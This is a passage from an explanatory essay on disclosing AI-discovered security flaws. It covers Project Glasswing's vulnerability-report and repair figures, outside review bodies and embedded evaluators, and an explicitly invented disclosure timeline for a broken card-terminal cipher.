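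An embargo agreement should state in advance which events will end it early, because an end date isn't always enough. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) treats the November rumours as a case study and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Aaronson's case for publishing once the rumours began is strong for the lattice papers, because nobody was rushing to repair anything and the wait mainly gave reviewers time to check the work. Publishing once rumours begin would be a poor rule for a practical attack, since anyone could force publication by starting a rumour.

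### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the largest trial of releasing a dangerous ability to defenders first. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The project had about 50 partners by late May and later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

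In the first weeks the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but they can follow the open-source programs that Anthropic searched itself. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the May figures below for reports and repairs from Anthropic's dashboard. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

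| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its count of repairs by about three. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers can fix a flaw without Anthropic noticing.

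VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that these 217 are among the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, and that neither number includes repairs partners made to their own products. The 629 figure is the better measure of how many flaws have a fix, but it is still only 12% of those reported.

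Checking is also slow. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and found that 94% were real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. It has sent thousands of unchecked reports straight to maintainers, often at their request, which leaves the checking to maintainers who are already overworked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

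Receiving too many security reports can lead a project to stop handling some of them privately. KIberblick reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many were arriving.

Companies that own their code have done better than open-source projects at repairing flaws. Businesses used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own software, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, verified each of 120 flaws before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects, but the result suggests that a laboratory would do more good by sending fewer reports, each with proof and a tested repair, so that maintainers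 have time to make the repairs while defenders still have a head start.

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it while withholding the details. The ledger will eventually address part of this complaint, since anyone can check a flaw once its embargo ends, but it doesn't cover what the partners found.

### Outside reviewers

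A trusted group can examine a finding in full and tell everyone else how worried to be. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) launched during the November rumours. CIRG's *Cryptography Incident Review Group* lists 21 members, mostly university professors, who serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects.

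CIRG estimated in its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component of a key, but both standards keep that size fixed and add more components for greater security. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

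The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also urged laboratories to share which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried. That would be valuable evidence, but an omission can reveal a secret. If a laboratory lists nine common ciphers that withstood its model and leaves out the tenth, readers will know which one to examine. The laboratory would have to withhold the whole list until it could publish its result for the tenth.

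CIRG's statement covers only the lattice papers. The group can review only what a laboratory chooses to send.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can learn things it didn't volunteer. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

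These terms would probably let a laboratory remove the details of an attack on a cipher, as they should. It matters more whether an evaluator could still report that the laboratory knew of a serious flaw and had told nobody. If that fact is also confidential, the evaluator can only press the laboratory in private. Publishing it could prompt adversaries to search for the flaw, so an evaluator who is allowed to publish should first give the laboratory a short deadline to warn defenders.

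METR works with both companies so, if its agreements allowed, it could confirm that both had found the same weakness without passing either company's method to the other. Defenders would learn that the weakness had been rediscovered quickly. But an organisation with access to two laboratories is also an attractive target for spies.

### A worked procedure

Suppose 40 manufacturers build an encryption method called Larch into shops' card terminals. A laboratory's unreleased model works out how to recover a terminal's secret key in two days, using $20,000 of computing. Larch and the procedure below are both invented.

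Before it found anything, the laboratory had set up a panel of three: its head of security, an outside cryptographer and a coordinator from an organisation such as CERT/CC. The head of security sends the first notices and doesn't need approval from anyone who sells the model. After that, any two members can bring a date forward, but all three must agree to a delay, and they can agree to only one, of at most 60 days. Day 1 is the day the laboratory's staff confirm that the attack works.

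| Day | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other two panel members | The full attack, on an isolated computer |
| 1 | The national cyber defence agency | The name of the method, the cost of an attack and a demonstration on a key the agency has just made |
| 1 | The public | A salted hash, in a batch that the laboratory posts every week |
| 30 | The manufacturers, payment networks, rival laboratories and foreign cyber agencies | Advice to replace Larch and nine other old methods by day 180, with tested software |
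| 180 | The public | The name of the flawed method, how serious the flaw is and what to do about terminals that still use it |

The laboratory posts hashes every week, including meaningless ones when it has found nothing, so a new hash doesn't signal a discovery. The government gets a first look for only 29 days, while the panel checks the attack and engineers test the replacement. The agency can ask for a delay like anyone else, though a government with the legal power to order secrecy could overrule the panel.

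The manufacturers can replace Larch without knowing how the attack works. Suppose this would take them three years without a warning and 150 days with one. By the rule above, warning them on day 30 is worthwhile even if one of them leaks the warning immediately, unless the leak makes an adversary's search more than about seven times as fast. To limit how much a leak would help, the notice covers ten methods without identifying the broken one. Rival laboratories get the same notice, which leaves out any details about the model that found the flaw, including its release date.

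On day 180 some shops will still have terminals too old to update. The panel therefore waits to publish the method until 95% of terminals have switched or a year has passed, whichever comes first. It then publishes the salt and the original document, so that anyone can check them against the day 1 hash.

The panel writes its emergency announcements on day 1, because there will be no time to argue about the wording after a leak. Its response depends on what has got out:

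- If there is only a vague rumour, the laboratory gives the reply it gives to every rumour, true or false: it doesn't comment on unpublished findings.
- If someone credibly names Larch as the weak method, the panel confirms it the same day, states how serious the flaw is and which common methods don't share it, and releases the replacement software. It keeps the attack secret.
- If the attack itself leaks, or criminals start using it, the panel publishes within 24 hours everything that shops and banks need to detect and block it. Shops that can't update a terminal switch it off.

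If the coordinator can't reach the other two members within six hours, the coordinator can publish alone.
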